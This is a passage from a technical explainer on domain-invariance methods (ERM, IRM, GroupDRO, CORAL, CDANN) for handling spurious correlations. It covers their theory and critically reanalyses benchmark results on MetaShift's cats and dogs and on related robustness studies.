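The proof uses the fact that predictions computed from the features cannot differ more between domains than the features do. If the true labels differ more than the features do, the predictions must differ from the labels in at least one domain. The bound covers partial alignment and any pair of label distributions, but it is loose, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The table compares it with the direct argument for exactly aligned features.

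| Minority share $p$ | Average error, direct argument | Average error, bound of Zhao and colleagues | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | At least 38% | At least 12% | At most 57% |
| 6% | At least 44% | At least 17% | At most 53% |
| 1% | At least 49% | At least 23% | At most 51% |

The last column follows from the direct argument. The best compromise is to answer "cat" for half the pictures in each place. At $p = 6\%$, a classifier that does this could get every minority picture right, but it would mislabel 44 of every 94 indoor cats. Exact alignment therefore harms the majority groups, which ordinary training handles well.

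In domain adaptation, the outdoor pictures have no labels, so the training loss does not measure the damage there. If the classifier labels every indoor picture correctly, $q$ is 0.94 and at least 88% of its outdoor answers are wrong. Without outdoor labels, alignment can do harm even when the label proportions are equal. Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which each domain is split evenly between two classes, but the network aligns the domains with their labels reversed, so every reduction in one domain's error raises the other's by the same amount. When both domains have labels, as in the comparisons of the five methods, such a reversal would show up in the classification loss.

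Zhao and colleagues also trained a domain-adversarial network (DANN), CDANN's predecessor, to transfer between three collections of handwritten and printed digits with different label proportions. Accuracy on the unlabelled collection rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, even though accuracy on the labelled collection kept improving. The decline is consistent with the theorem, but the collections also differ in appearance, so unequal label proportions may not be the only cause. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) draws a strong conclusion from the theorem, calling methods that combine invariant features with low error on the labelled domain "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

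### Why CORAL only leans towards this outcome

CORAL does not impose exact alignment, so the 44% bound does not apply to it directly. Its penalty is finite, and a network can accept some mismatch in return for a lower classification loss. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains' feature distributions give to any event. The rates of "cat" answers can then differ by up to $\delta$, and the lower bound on average error becomes

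$$50\% - p - \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

At $p = 6\%$, an average error of 10% requires $\delta$ to be at least 0.68, so an accurate classifier needs features that remain very different indoors and outdoors.

A network can also lower CORAL's penalty without bringing the distributions closer in this sense. If it multiplies all its features by 0.1 and the classifier multiplies its weights by 10, every prediction stays the same, but the penalty's mean term falls by a factor of 100 and its covariance term by a factor of 10,000. IRMv1 prevents the equivalent rescaling by fixing its multiplier at 1. In CORAL, a penalty on large weights or a limited training time may limit the rescaling.

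A classifier can have a CORAL penalty of zero and still be perfectly accurate, because means and covariances do not determine a distribution. Suppose one feature is positive for cats and negative for dogs, with a size of 1 for majority pictures and 15.7 for minority ones. Indoors, its mean is $0.94 \times 1 - 0.06 \times 15.7 \approx 0$. The outdoor mean is also about zero, and the two variances are equal. The sign of the feature still identifies every animal. However, the minority pictures must be much further from the decision boundary than the majority ones, 99 times as far at $p = 1\%$, and training is not guaranteed to find this solution. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) lists the restriction to second-order statistics as a limitation of CORAL, but here that restriction allows an accurate classifier.

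Balancing the classes within each domain removes the conflict. If half the pictures in each place show cats, $p$ is 50% and the forced error is zero. In *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022) build on this idea without context labels. They train a generative model to infer the context of each image, then form batches by matching images of different classes with similar inferred contexts. They use these batches with ERM, IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL. They also prove that the best classifier for perfectly balanced data has the lowest worst-case risk if, for every possible environment where label and context are correlated, there is another in which the classifier fitted to the first does worse than random guessing.

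### CDANN's adversarial game

CDANN compares images only with others of the same class. An indoor cat has the same shape as an outdoor cat, so shape can pass this comparison however unevenly the cats are divided between the two places. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, set up the comparison as a game between a feature extractor and a *discriminator*, a second network that estimates which domain an image came from. Training repeats four steps:

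1. Draw labelled images from every domain and compute their features.
2. Pass each image's features and class to the discriminator, which gives a probability for each domain.
3. Change the discriminator's parameters to make these probabilities more accurate.
4. Change the feature extractor's parameters to make the probabilities less accurate and the class predictions more accurate. Update the classifier for class accuracy as well.

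Let $T(x)$ be the features of image $x$, let $P^m$ be the distribution of images in domain $m$, and let $D_j^m$ be the probability that the discriminator for class $j$ gives to domain $m$. With $C$ domains, the game for that class is

$$\min_T \max_{D_j} \sum_{m=1}^{C} \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P^m(x\mid y=j)}\big[\log D_j^m(T(x))\big], \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{C} D_j^m = 1 .$$

For fixed features, the best discriminator compares how common a feature value $z$ is in each domain:

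$$D_j^m(z) = \frac{P^m(z \mid y=j)}{\sum_{n} P^n(z \mid y=j)} .$$

In the earlier example of two photograph albums, 95% of the cats in the first album are indoors, compared with 80% in the second. Using only the background, the best discriminator gives an indoor cat a probability of $0.95/(0.95+0.80) = 54\%$ of coming from the first album, and an outdoor cat a probability of $0.05/(0.05+0.20) = 20\%$. Li and colleagues prove that the value of the game is lowest exactly when the class's features have the same distribution in every domain. The best discriminator then gives every domain a probability of $1/C$. Rescaling the features doesn't lower the game's value, since an ideal discriminator can undo it.

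They add a second game with one discriminator for all classes, because some classes may have too few examples for a reliable discriminator of their own. Each image in domain $m$ with label $y$ gets the weight

$$\beta^m(y) = \frac{N^m}{L\,N_y^m},$$

where $L$ is the number of classes, $N^m$ is the number of images in the domain, and $N_y^m$ is the number of those with label $y$. At $p = 6\%$, an indoor cat has a weight of 0.53 and an indoor dog 8.3, so each class makes up half of the weighted total. This correction removes the difference in label proportions that caused the 44% error. The full objective adds both games, multiplied by $\lambda$, to the classification loss. DomainBed's defaults for CDANN are $\lambda = 1$ and one update of the discriminator for each update of the feature extractor.

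If the domains are indoor and outdoor pictures, exact class-conditional matching makes the classifier equally accurate on indoor and outdoor cats, and likewise for dogs, so there is no accuracy gap between majority and minority groups of the same class. A classifier that uses the background violates this condition, while one that uses shape and has 90% accuracy in every group satisfies it. Constant features also satisfy it, so the method still needs the classification loss to keep the features informative.

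### Two methods with the same name

CDANN can refer to either of two methods. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) introduced the cat and dog photographs used as the running example here and compared all five methods on them. For CDANN, Liang and Zou cite *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long and colleagues, 2017), but they ran the DomainBed implementation, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute that method to Li and colleagues. The published scores are therefore for Li and colleagues' method.

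The method of Long and colleagues, usually called CDAN, is for domain adaptation, where images from the new domain have no labels. Its discriminator therefore uses the classifier's predicted class probabilities $g$ in place of the true class. A simple version, which *IDAL* (2025) describes, joins the features $f$ and the predictions $g$ into one list. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* instead multiplies every feature by every class probability. With $f = (2, -1)$ and $g = (0.9, 0.1)$, the discriminator's input is $(1.8,\ 0.2,\ -0.9,\ -0.1)$. This input can become very large when there are many features and classes, so the method can replace the full product with a smaller random approximation.

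This difference matters most for minority images. If a classifier relies on the background and labels an outdoor cat "dog", CDAN compares that image mainly with images of dogs. Li and colleagues' method uses the true label and compares the image with those of other cats, so the discriminator can detect that its features differ from those of indoor cats.

### Should the features match overall or within each class?

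*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) argues that the right comparison depends on how the data arose. It calls a predictor *counterfactually invariant* if changing an irrelevant attribute $Z$ of an input, and everything $Z$ affects in that input, would leave the prediction unchanged. For the pet photographs, moving the same cat from a sofa to a lawn should not change the prediction. A dataset rarely contains both versions of a picture, so the paper derives conditions on the predictions $f(X)$ that we can test on ordinary data.

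In the pet photographs, the label is a cause of the features, since the animal determines the shape in the picture. A predictor that uses only the shape will predict "cat" more often indoors, because cats are more common there. Among cats alone, its predictions do not depend on the place. The correct condition is therefore independence within each class, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. Li and colleagues give a similar causal argument for CDANN, that in computer vision the object's class is usually a cause of the image's features.

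The condition changes when the input causes the label. Veitch and colleagues use the example of predicting how many readers will vote a product review helpful. The text influences the votes, and the irrelevant attribute is whether the review is positive. Suppose that book reviews tend to be positive and that people who buy books vote more generously. Writing quality can then be unrelated to sentiment across all reviews. But among reviews with many votes, a badly written one probably got them for another reason, such as being about a book, and is therefore more likely to be positive. Comparing only reviews with the same label would thus create a correlation between writing quality and sentiment, so the correct condition is overall independence, $f(X) \perp Z$. If sentiment and votes are instead correlated because of how the examples were selected, and the correlation is purely spurious, the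 correct condition is again independence within each class.

Veitch and colleagues tested both conditions on text by training BERT, a language model, with an added penalty. In one experiment, the label was a review's star rating, and they altered the words "the" and "a" to create a spurious signal. Reversing this signal changed 1.4% of predicted labels with the within-class penalty, and 2.8% with the best setting of the overall penalty. In another experiment, the label was the product's category and sentiment was irrelevant. There, the overall penalty made predictions more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives.

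They also used MultiNLI, the sentence task on which GroupDRO had its clearest advantage. Annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, so the label again comes before the input. The within-class penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the overall penalty did not improve on ordinary training. When the within-class penalty was too strong, the model gave every input the same label, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

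For tasks like the pet photographs, these results support comparing domains within each class, as CDANN does, over comparing them with all classes pooled, as CORAL does. However, the results come from text and from a different kind of penalty. Matching within each class is also a weaker condition than true invariance, because a classifier could get 90% of cats right in each place and still change its answer when a particular cat moves outdoors.

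### The choice of domains

Veitch and colleagues compare inputs with different values of the attribute, whereas CORAL and CDANN compare domains. These comparisons are the same if the domains are indoor and outdoor pictures, but if the domains are hospitals, cameras or albums, the comparisons differ and the methods respond to different features. The table assumes equal numbers of cats and dogs overall.

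| Domains | Shape, all images | Background, all images | Shape, within a class | Background, within a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor and outdoor pictures | Differs | Differs | Same | Differs completely |
| Majority and minority groups | Same | Same | Same | Differs completely |
| Albums with $p = 5\%$ and $p = 20\%$ | Same | Same | Same | Differs slightly |
| Albums with equal $p$ | Same | Same | Same | Same |

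In each of the albums with different minority shares, half the pictures are indoors, so a network that uses only the background has no CORAL penalty. A network that uses both background and shape has one, because the two features are more strongly correlated in the first album. Dropping either feature removes the penalty. The background gives the right label in 87.5% of these pictures, so if the shape does so in 90%, the classification loss only slightly favors keeping the shape. CDANN's discriminator can use the background to tell the albums apart, but even at its best it identifies a cat's album only 57.5% of the time. If both albums have the same $p$, neither method has a difference between them to reduce.

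Splitting the data into majority and minority groups also rebalances it, because DomainBed draws one batch from every domain at each step. The minority groups then make up half of the training examples regardless of their true share, so the background no longer predicts the label. This would help any method, including ERM. Liang and Zou do not specify which split they used as domains, although they note that DomainBed's ERM implicitly upsamples small domains. CORAL's average error in their test at $p = 6\%$ was 18%, so if their domains were indoor and outdoor pictures, CORAL was far from exact alignment.

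### When the minority has only a few images

CDANN's comparison within classes depends on the minority images. Take indoor and outdoor domains, and a training set of 1,700 pictures, the size that Liang and Zou used. If the minority pictures divide evenly between outdoor cats and indoor dogs, DomainBed's default batch of 32 images per domain gives these numbers:

| Minority share $p$ | Outdoor cats in the training set | Average number in an outdoor batch | Outdoor batches with no cats |
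|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 102 | 3.8 | 2% |
| 6% | 51 | 1.9 | 14% |
| 1% | 8 or 9 | 0.3 | 72% |

At $p = 1\%$, most steps have no outdoor cats to compare with the indoor ones. When one appears, the class weights make it count 99 times as much as an outdoor dog, so the updates are noisy. The discriminator can also memorize eight or nine cats by their fur or pose. The feature extractor then learns to remove those details, which helps little with new outdoor cats. Li and colleagues' proof assumes the discriminator has access to the full distribution of each class, and they warn that their class-by-class game can overfit when a class has few examples. The shared discriminator in their second game may help, since it can learn to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones using both cats and dogs.

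Kim, Jo and colleagues similarly warn in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) that alignment estimates in domain adaptation can become unreliable when one domain has little data.

CORAL avoids this problem with indoor and outdoor domains because it computes each mean and covariance from all 32 images in a batch, whatever their class. Its estimates are still rough. Liang and Zou used a ResNet-18, which produces 512 features per image, so each covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries to estimate from 32 images. As the minority shrinks, these estimates don't necessarily get noisier, but the penalty on the animal's shape grows.

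## How do the five methods compare as the minority share shrinks?

Liang and Zou compared all five methods on photographs of cats and dogs while cutting the minority share from 12% to 6% and then to 1%. At 1%, every method's worst-group accuracy fell sharply. Most of the alternatives did better than ERM at that level, but the experiment was too small to rank them. Two larger studies of some of the same methods found little gain from them.

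### How MetaShift controls the minority share

Liang and Zou built MetaShift from Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 photographs with labels for the objects in each. They sorted the pictures of each class by context, which could be another object ("cat with sink"), a property such as colour, or a general setting such as indoors. This produced 12,868 sets of pictures across 410 classes, with an average of about 200 pictures per set.

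These are ordinary photographs, whereas Waterbirds pastes birds onto backgrounds, but experimenters can still choose the minority share. Liang and Zou kept the training set at 1,700 pictures and changed only the proportion of outdoor cats and indoor dogs. There were 204 of these at $p = 12\%$, 102 at 6% and 17 at 1%. The test set had 576 pictures, balanced across the four groups. Every method started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and used the same random crops, flips and colour changes.

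The indoor and outdoor labels come from Visual Genome's annotations, which can be wrong or incomplete. Liang and Zou argue that such errors make the task more realistic, but the errors also make the smallest minority share less certain. If 2% of the 1,683 majority pictures at $p = 1\%$ had the wrong place label, about 34 more pictures than intended would break the pattern, and the true minority share would be 3%.

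### Results for cats and dogs

All figures are test accuracies in percent.

| Method | Worst group, $p=12\%$ | Worst group, 6% | Worst group, 1% | Average, 12% | Average, 6% | Average, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.5 | 70.1 | 56.2 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 75.9 |
| IRM | 72.9 | 71.5 | 52.8 | 82.5 | 83.0 | 77.3 |
| GroupDRO | 70.1 | 71.5 | 57.6 | 83.7 | 81.8 | 76.2 |
| CORAL | 66.7 | 69.4 | 59.7 | 83.5 | 81.6 | 75.5 |
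| CDANN | 75.0 | 70.1 | 62.5 | 83.6 | 81.0 | 77.4 |

The minority share affected worst-group accuracy more than the choice of method did. Cutting the number of minority images from 204 to 102 lowered the five methods' mean worst-group accuracy only from 71.2% to 70.5%, but cutting it to 17 lowered the mean to 57.8%.

Even then, none of the networks relied on the background alone, which would have given 0% accuracy on the worst group. Pretraining is a likely reason, since the networks had already learned features for recognizing objects.

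CDANN had the highest worst-group accuracy at minority shares of 12% and 1%, and tied with ERM at 6%. Its lead at 1% came with no visible loss of accuracy on the other three groups, where it averaged 82.4%, against 82.5% for ERM.

### Ten classes, and a second source of photographs

Liang and Zou repeated the experiment in two other forms. In the first, they added eight more animals, including bears, cows and zebras, so the network had to choose among ten classes. They varied the contexts of only the cats and dogs and tested only on those two classes.

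For the second, they applied the MetaShift procedure to COCO, another photo collection with labelled objects. They defined "indoor" by objects such as furniture and kitchen equipment and "outdoor" by objects such as vehicles and sports equipment. This version had 3,000 training pictures, 524 test pictures, and minority shares of 13%, 7% and 1%. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

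| Method | Ten classes, 12% | Ten classes, 6% | Ten classes, 1% | COCO, 13% | COCO, 7% | COCO, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.6 (78.9) | 63.8 (76.9) | 33.9 (70.3) | 72.2 (82.6) | 69.8 (82.1) | 45.2 (73.9) |
| IRM | 61.4 (78.0) | 54.3 (76.4) | 44.3 (72.8) | 76.5 (80.5) | 67.2 (79.4) | 45.8 (79.1) |
| GroupDRO | 63.0 (78.5) | 66.9 (77.8) | 52.0 (72.6) | 73.0 (82.1) | 66.7 (81.1) | 50.0 (74.2) |
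| CORAL | 61.4 (78.7) | 54.3 (76.4) | 38.6 (71.3) | 80.9 (82.4) | 69.5 (80.1) | 56.5 (75.0) |
| CDANN | 68.5 (78.3) | 59.1 (77.3) | 56.7 (70.9) | 79.4 (83.4) | 69.0 (80.5) | 52.7 (74.8) |

Performance fell sharply in both versions when the minority share dropped to 1%. ERM lost 30 points between 6% and 1% in the ten-class version and 25 points between 7% and 1% on COCO.

Averaging worst-group accuracy over the three versions removes some of the fluctuation:

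| Method | 12–13% | 6–7% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.4 | 67.9 | 45.1 |
| IRM | 70.3 | 64.3 | 47.6 |
| GroupDRO | 68.7 | 68.4 | 53.2 |
| CORAL | 69.7 | 64.4 | 51.6 |
| CDANN | 74.3 | 66.1 | 57.3 |

CDANN leads at the largest and smallest minority shares but comes third in between, at 6–7%, behind GroupDRO and ERM. Its advantage therefore does not grow steadily as the minority shrinks.

IRM is closest to ERM at 1%, with a mean lead of 2.5 points. This agrees only loosely with the earlier prediction that IRM should have little effect when so few pictures break the pattern, since its lead ranged from $-3.5$ points in the original version to $+10.4$ in the ten-class one. On COCO, IRM had the highest average accuracy at 1%, by more than 4 points, but its worst-group accuracy was almost the same as ERM's, so the gain came from the other groups.

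### Do the alternatives beat ERM?

Liang and Zou conclude that ERM has the best average accuracy when the minority share is large, that the other methods "typically outperform ERM" on the worst group, and that none of them wins consistently. Four alternatives and three versions give 12 comparisons with ERM at each share.

| Minority share | Alternatives ahead of ERM, worst group | Alternatives ahead of ERM, average |
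|---|---|---|
| 12–13% | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| 6–7% | 3 of 12, and one tie | 3 of 12 |
| 1% | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

Over all three shares, the alternatives had better worst-group accuracy than ERM in 21 of 36 comparisons. "Typically" fits the results at 1% but not those at 6–7%, where ERM usually did better. The claim about average accuracy fits the counts, although the margins are tiny. In the original version, ERM's lead over GroupDRO at 12% was two test pictures out of 576.

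Eleven wins out of twelve overstates the evidence against ERM, because all four comparisons within a version use the same ERM network, so one unlucky ERM run would give the alternatives four wins at once. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, a result at least this lopsided would have a probability of about 0.3%. It is better to use ERM's rank in each version, which was last of the five in two versions and second to last in the other. If all five methods were equally good and the versions were independent, ERM would do this badly with a probability of $4/125$, or 3.2%. The chance of seeing such a result at one or more of three minority shares is about 9%.

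The versions are not fully independent either. Visual Genome took its photographs from the overlap between COCO and another collection, so some pictures may appear in both sources. The ten-class version also reuses the cat-and-dog task. The results at 1% are suggestive evidence that the alternatives help when the minority is very small, but weaker than the number of wins implies.

### How large is the noise?

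The test set has 576 pictures in four equal groups of 144. At $p = 1\%$, CDANN classified 90 pictures correctly in its worst group (62.5%) and ERM classified 81 in its worst group (56.2%), a difference of nine pictures.

The standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ pictures is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}},$$

which gives 4.0 points for CDANN and 4.1 for ERM. If the two errors are independent, the difference of 6.2 points has a standard error of 5.8 points. Test groups of about 960 pictures, nearly seven times as large, would be needed to detect a difference of this size reliably, meaning with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level.

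Testing both networks on the same pictures can make the comparison more precise, but only if they have the same worst group and tend to make the same mistakes. A lead of nine pictures would be significant at the 5% level only if their predictions differed on at most 21 of the 144 pictures.

The gap between the best and worst of several methods is also misleading, because chance alone will spread them out. Five equally good methods with independent errors of this size would differ by 9.6 points from best to worst, on average, at $p = 1\%$. The observed spread was 9.7 points. At 12% the expected spread is 8.8 points and the observed one was 8.3. At 6% the five methods were closer together than chance would suggest, within about 2 points. (Sharing the test pictures reduces the expected spread somewhat.)

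Worst-group accuracy is also biased downward, because the lowest of several noisy measurements tends to fall below its true value. If both minority groups had a true accuracy of 60%, the lower of the two measured values would average 57.7%. This bias affects all five methods, so it changes their absolute scores more than their order.

In the ten-class version at a 1% minority share, CDANN's 22.8-point lead over ERM is too large to attribute to the choice of test images. It is nearly four standard errors if the test groups were about as large as in the original. CORAL's 11.3-point lead on COCO is borderline, at 1.8 standard errors.

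But these calculations cover only the test pictures. Training results also vary with the order of the pictures and the choice of which 17 minority pictures to include, since a different 17 might contain clearer animals or more typical backgrounds. Measuring this variation would take several training runs with fresh draws, and Liang and Zou give no error bars. All fifteen worst-group accuracies in the original version correspond to whole numbers of correct pictures out of 144. Averages over several runs would usually fall between these values, so each figure probably comes from a single run. CDANN's large lead in the ten-class version may therefore reflect a bad ERM run, a good CDANN run or a real advantage.

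### Which domains did the methods receive?

The comparison also depends on the domains, which Liang and Zou do not define. In the documentation for their code, MetaShift's *Getting Started*, the command for each method specifies two domains. But the training folders separate the pictures only by class, and a separate file lists each picture's group. The documentation does not explain how the program forms the two domains from the folders and the file.

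The most natural way to split the pictures into domains is indoor and outdoor. At $p = 1\%$, a network that used only the background would have an error rate of about 1% in each domain. GroupDRO in DomainBed minimizes the loss of the worst *domain*, so with similar errors in both it would behave much like ERM. Few batches would contain an outdoor cat for CDANN to compare with indoor ones, which makes its good results at 1% surprising under this split.

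Using the majority and minority groups as the domains instead would rebalance the training data for every method, including ERM. Every step would draw 32 pictures per domain, so each of the 17 minority pictures would appear about twice.

Liang and Zou's remark that the ERM code upsamples small domains is weak evidence for this second arrangement. If cats and dogs were equally common and the minority were split evenly between them, the indoor and outdoor domains would be the same size and there would be nothing to upsample. But the remark may only describe how DomainBed works in general. If upsampling did occur, ERM without it might have done worse than the figures above, so the alternatives' advantage over ordinary training could be larger than it looks.

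Liang and Zou used DomainBed's default hyperparameters throughout to treat the methods alike, but this may not make the comparison fair. GroupDRO depends on strong regularization, and the settings Liang and Zou list include no strong weight penalty. The right penalty strength for IRM changes by orders of magnitude as the minority shrinks. ERM has fewer settings to get wrong, though tuning could help it too. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already found that a carefully tuned ERM could match methods like these.

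How Liang and Zou chose when to stop training is a smaller uncertainty. In the documentation's file listing for this experiment, the only balanced set is a validation set, and there is no separate test set. If they used the same images to choose the stopping point and to report results, every score would be slightly too high.

### How the groups affect one another in training

In another experiment, Liang and Zou looked at how learning from one context changes performance on others. They trained on 50 pictures from each of 26 sets of cat and dog pictures and held out 22 more sets for testing. After every training step, they recorded how the loss changed on each set of validation pictures. They then used linear regression to estimate how much each training set contributed to each change.

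Indoor cats and indoor dogs conflicted strongly, meaning that training on one raised the loss on the other. We would expect this of a network that uses the background, since an indoor cat strengthens the link between "indoors" and "cat", and an indoor dog weakens it. Yet these conflicts seemed useful. Training on indoor dogs, such as dogs with sheets, helped most with the held-out pictures of dogs with other animals, even though those were mostly outdoor scenes. Training on outdoor dogs with trucks helped less. Liang and Zou suggest that the conflict forces the network to learn features that work both indoors and outdoors.

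Some sets had almost no effect on the others, including cats with faucets and dogs with frisbees. When Liang and Zou removed these two from training, the network still correctly classified 98.1% of the cats with faucets and 96.6% of the dogs with frisbees, so both sets were probably too easy for it to learn much from them.

This could plausibly explain the drop at $p = 1\%$. Seventeen pattern-breaking pictures conflict with the other 1,683, but they appear too rarely to have much influence under ordinary training. But the experiment used equal numbers from every set and did not vary the minority share, so it does not test this explanation directly.

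### Contexts absent from training

Liang and Zou also tested the five methods on domain generalization. They calculated the distance between two contexts from the number of pictures the contexts share, directly and through related contexts. In one cat-and-dog task, they trained networks on 400 pictures and tested them on 129 pictures of dogs with shelves. The training cats were always on sofas and beds. When the training dogs were with cabinets and beds, a distance of 0.44 from the test context, ERM had the best accuracy at 84.4%. When the training dogs were with boats and surfboards, at a distance of 1.43, ERM scored 24.0% and IRM did best with 34.1%. Across this task and three others with different pairs of classes, ERM was always best at the smallest distance, but the alternatives beat it in 14 of 16 comparisons at the largest. The test sets contained only one of the two classes, though,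 so a network could score higher by giving that answer more often. In a ten-class version of the cat-and-dog task, only two of the four alternatives beat ERM at the largest distance.

### Adding pattern-breaking images one dataset at a time

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) varied the number of pattern-breaking images in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, a much larger study with 19 methods, six datasets and more than 85,000 trained networks. They started with a training set in which the label and the spurious attribute always went together, then added $N$ images from a distribution in which the two were independent. They kept $N$ at 1 or more, because with $N = 0$ nothing in the data indicates which of the two properties is the label.

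Some of the added images fit the pattern by chance, so $N$ overstates the number that break it. With pets, half of the added images would be indoor cats or outdoor dogs. In dSprites, which has computer-drawn squares, ellipses and hearts in three colours, a third would fit the pattern.

Four of the datasets show simple objects or toys, and the spurious attribute is the object's colour or the lighting. The other two are closer to real use. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Wiles and colleagues arranged the correlated images so that each hospital supplied either only tumours or only healthy tissue. In iWildCam, which contains wildlife camera pictures, they linked each animal to the location where it appeared most often.

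Wiles and colleagues tested ERM, IRM and CORAL, but not GroupDRO. Instead of CDANN they used DANN, which compares domains with all classes pooled. Their design avoids several weaknesses of the MetaShift test. They searched over three learning rates and, for IRM, CORAL and DANN, four penalty strengths. They also repeated each experiment with five random seeds and drew a new set of $N$ images each time, so their results reflect variation in which images were drawn.

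Their baseline was a ResNet that already sampled rare combinations of label and attribute more often. To show a gain, a method therefore had to improve on group balancing, which is harder than improving on plain ERM.

By this standard, IRM, CORAL and similar methods offered limited improvement and rarely did much better than simple image augmentation. They improved most clearly under two other types of shift, where an attribute value was rare or missing in training regardless of the label. DANN did best of these methods. The alignment bound may explain why methods that match pooled features would gain less under a spurious correlation, though resampling should weaken that effect.

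The method that performed best under spurious correlation, consistently across different values of $N$, changed the training data. Wiles and colleagues trained an image generator, based on CycleGAN, to alter an image's attribute while keeping its label. For pets, this would turn an indoor cat into an outdoor one. They then trained the classifier on generated images in which every attribute value was equally common. Like GroupDRO, this method needs attribute labels for training, and its success depends on how well the generator works. Pretraining on ImageNet and ordinary augmentation also gave consistent gains when averaged over the datasets, though pretraining did not help with the spurious correlation in Camelyon17.

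No method was best everywhere, and the results depended heavily on which property served as the label. In one test on dSprites, Wiles and colleagues trained networks to recognize shapes but left some colours out of training, and the methods differed widely. When they instead left out some shapes and trained networks to predict colour, every method was almost perfect. Colour is easy for a network to learn, so the networks needed no special training to ignore shape. This suggests that the ranking on cats and dogs may not hold for a task whose core feature is easier or harder to learn.

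The way Wiles and colleagues selected hyperparameters for spurious correlations may have worked against the specialized methods. They used accuracy on validation images with the same correlation as the training set. When $N$ is small, a network that uses the spurious attribute has high accuracy on such images, so this procedure can reject the settings that would most help the minority.

### One counterexample in a hundred

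Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) extended this design to cases where several shifts occur together in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. For example, hair colour might correlate with gender in a set of training faces while most of the people are also smiling. They tested 26 methods and trained more than 100,000 networks.

In every setting with a spurious correlation, 1% of the training images were counterexamples. This share matches the hardest MetaShift condition, but the study does not show how the methods respond when it changes. The training sets were also very small. dSprites had 1,091 images and about 11 counterexamples. The other four controlled datasets had between 65 and 227 images, so each had only one or two counterexamples. Larger training sets for two of the datasets, with up to 194 and 340 images, gave broadly similar results.

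Jeon and colleagues tested ERM, GroupDRO and IRM, but not CDANN or plain CORAL. They also tested a version of another method, CausIRL, that uses a CORAL penalty. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five controlled datasets and all types of shift. RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions, such as colour changes, to the training images.

| Method | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
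|---|---|---|
| ERM (ResNet-18) | 62.4 | 81.5 |
| GroupDRO | 63.3 | 81.2 |
| IRM | 59.8 | 80.3 |
| CausIRL with CORAL penalty | 64.2 | 82.0 |
| RandAugment | 71.5 | 85.3 |

GroupDRO and ERM performed about the same, given the reported uncertainties of 0.5 to 0.9 points. IRM was slightly worse than ERM, and CausIRL slightly better. RandAugment improved on ERM by 9 points without pretraining and by nearly 4 with it. Pretraining added 19 points to ERM, far more than changing the training method did anywhere in the table.

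These averages mix different problems. Of the 33 settings that Jeon and colleagues made from each dataset, 21 include a spurious correlation, and the rest involve only rare or missing attribute values. The table gives average accuracy on test sets that contain every combination of attributes equally often, so a method could help the worst group without changing its average much. GroupDRO is the method whose benefit this would most likely understate.

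Model selection had the same weakness as in the earlier study. Jeon and colleagues ended training when accuracy stopped improving on validation images with the same correlation as the training set. A network that relied entirely on the spurious attribute would score about 99% on those images. GroupDRO's fixed settings also had no weight penalty, so early stopping was its main protection against fitting every training image.

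Spurious correlation was the hardest of the three basic shifts. Adding a second shift to it barely changed accuracy, whereas the other two shifts were harder in combination than either was alone. Methods that helped with one shift also tended to help with the others, even if they were designed for only one.

The large gains from augmentation may not extend to indoor and outdoor backgrounds. In two of the controlled datasets, the attributes are the colours of the object and the background, which random colour changes can disrupt directly. Wiles and colleagues similarly found that colour changes were essential on two datasets of coloured objects but harmful on Camelyon17, where colour can carry information about the tissue. Simple distortions cannot turn an indoor background into an outdoor one. The ERM networks in the MetaShift experiment were trained with random colour changes and still lost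 14 points on the worst group when the minority shrank from 6% to 1%.

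## Which methods do best across the standard benchmarks?

When every training image has a group label, GroupDRO beats ERM on most image benchmarks, but so does weighting the groups equally. IRM scores close to ERM on most of these benchmarks. Without group labels, GroupDRO can only balance the classes, which helps a lot when one class is rare and much less otherwise. Most of this evidence comes from SubpopBench, the benchmark Yang and colleagues built from the twelve datasets mentioned earlier.

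### How SubpopBench works

Nine of the twelve datasets contain images. Six consist of photographs: Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift's cats and dogs, NICO++, ImageNetBG and Living17. NICO++ has 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass, rock and water. In ImageNetBG, networks train on ordinary photographs of nine kinds of object and are tested on copies with substituted backgrounds. Living17 comes from BREEDS, so its test images show varieties of animal that are absent from training. The other three contain chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and CXRMultisite, which combines the two.

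Yang and colleagues tested 20 methods and trained more than 10,000 models. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of hyperparameters and reran the best one with three random seeds. The image networks were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, except on Living17, where they trained the network from scratch.

The comparison covered three conditions: with attribute labels for the training and validation images, with labels for the validation images only, and with no attribute labels. Under the first condition, models were chosen by their worst-group accuracy on the test set, so the scores are the best each method could reach, and a user would usually get less. ERM ignores attribute labels during training, so its results give an idea of how much this way of choosing models matters. Its worst-group accuracy on CheXpert was 50.2% under the first condition and 41.7% under the third.

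CDANN is not among the 20 methods. CORAL is, but the results tables have no row for it. The nearest substitute for CORAL is MMD (maximum mean discrepancy), which also penalizes differences between domains' feature distributions but is not limited to means and covariances.

### Results with group labels

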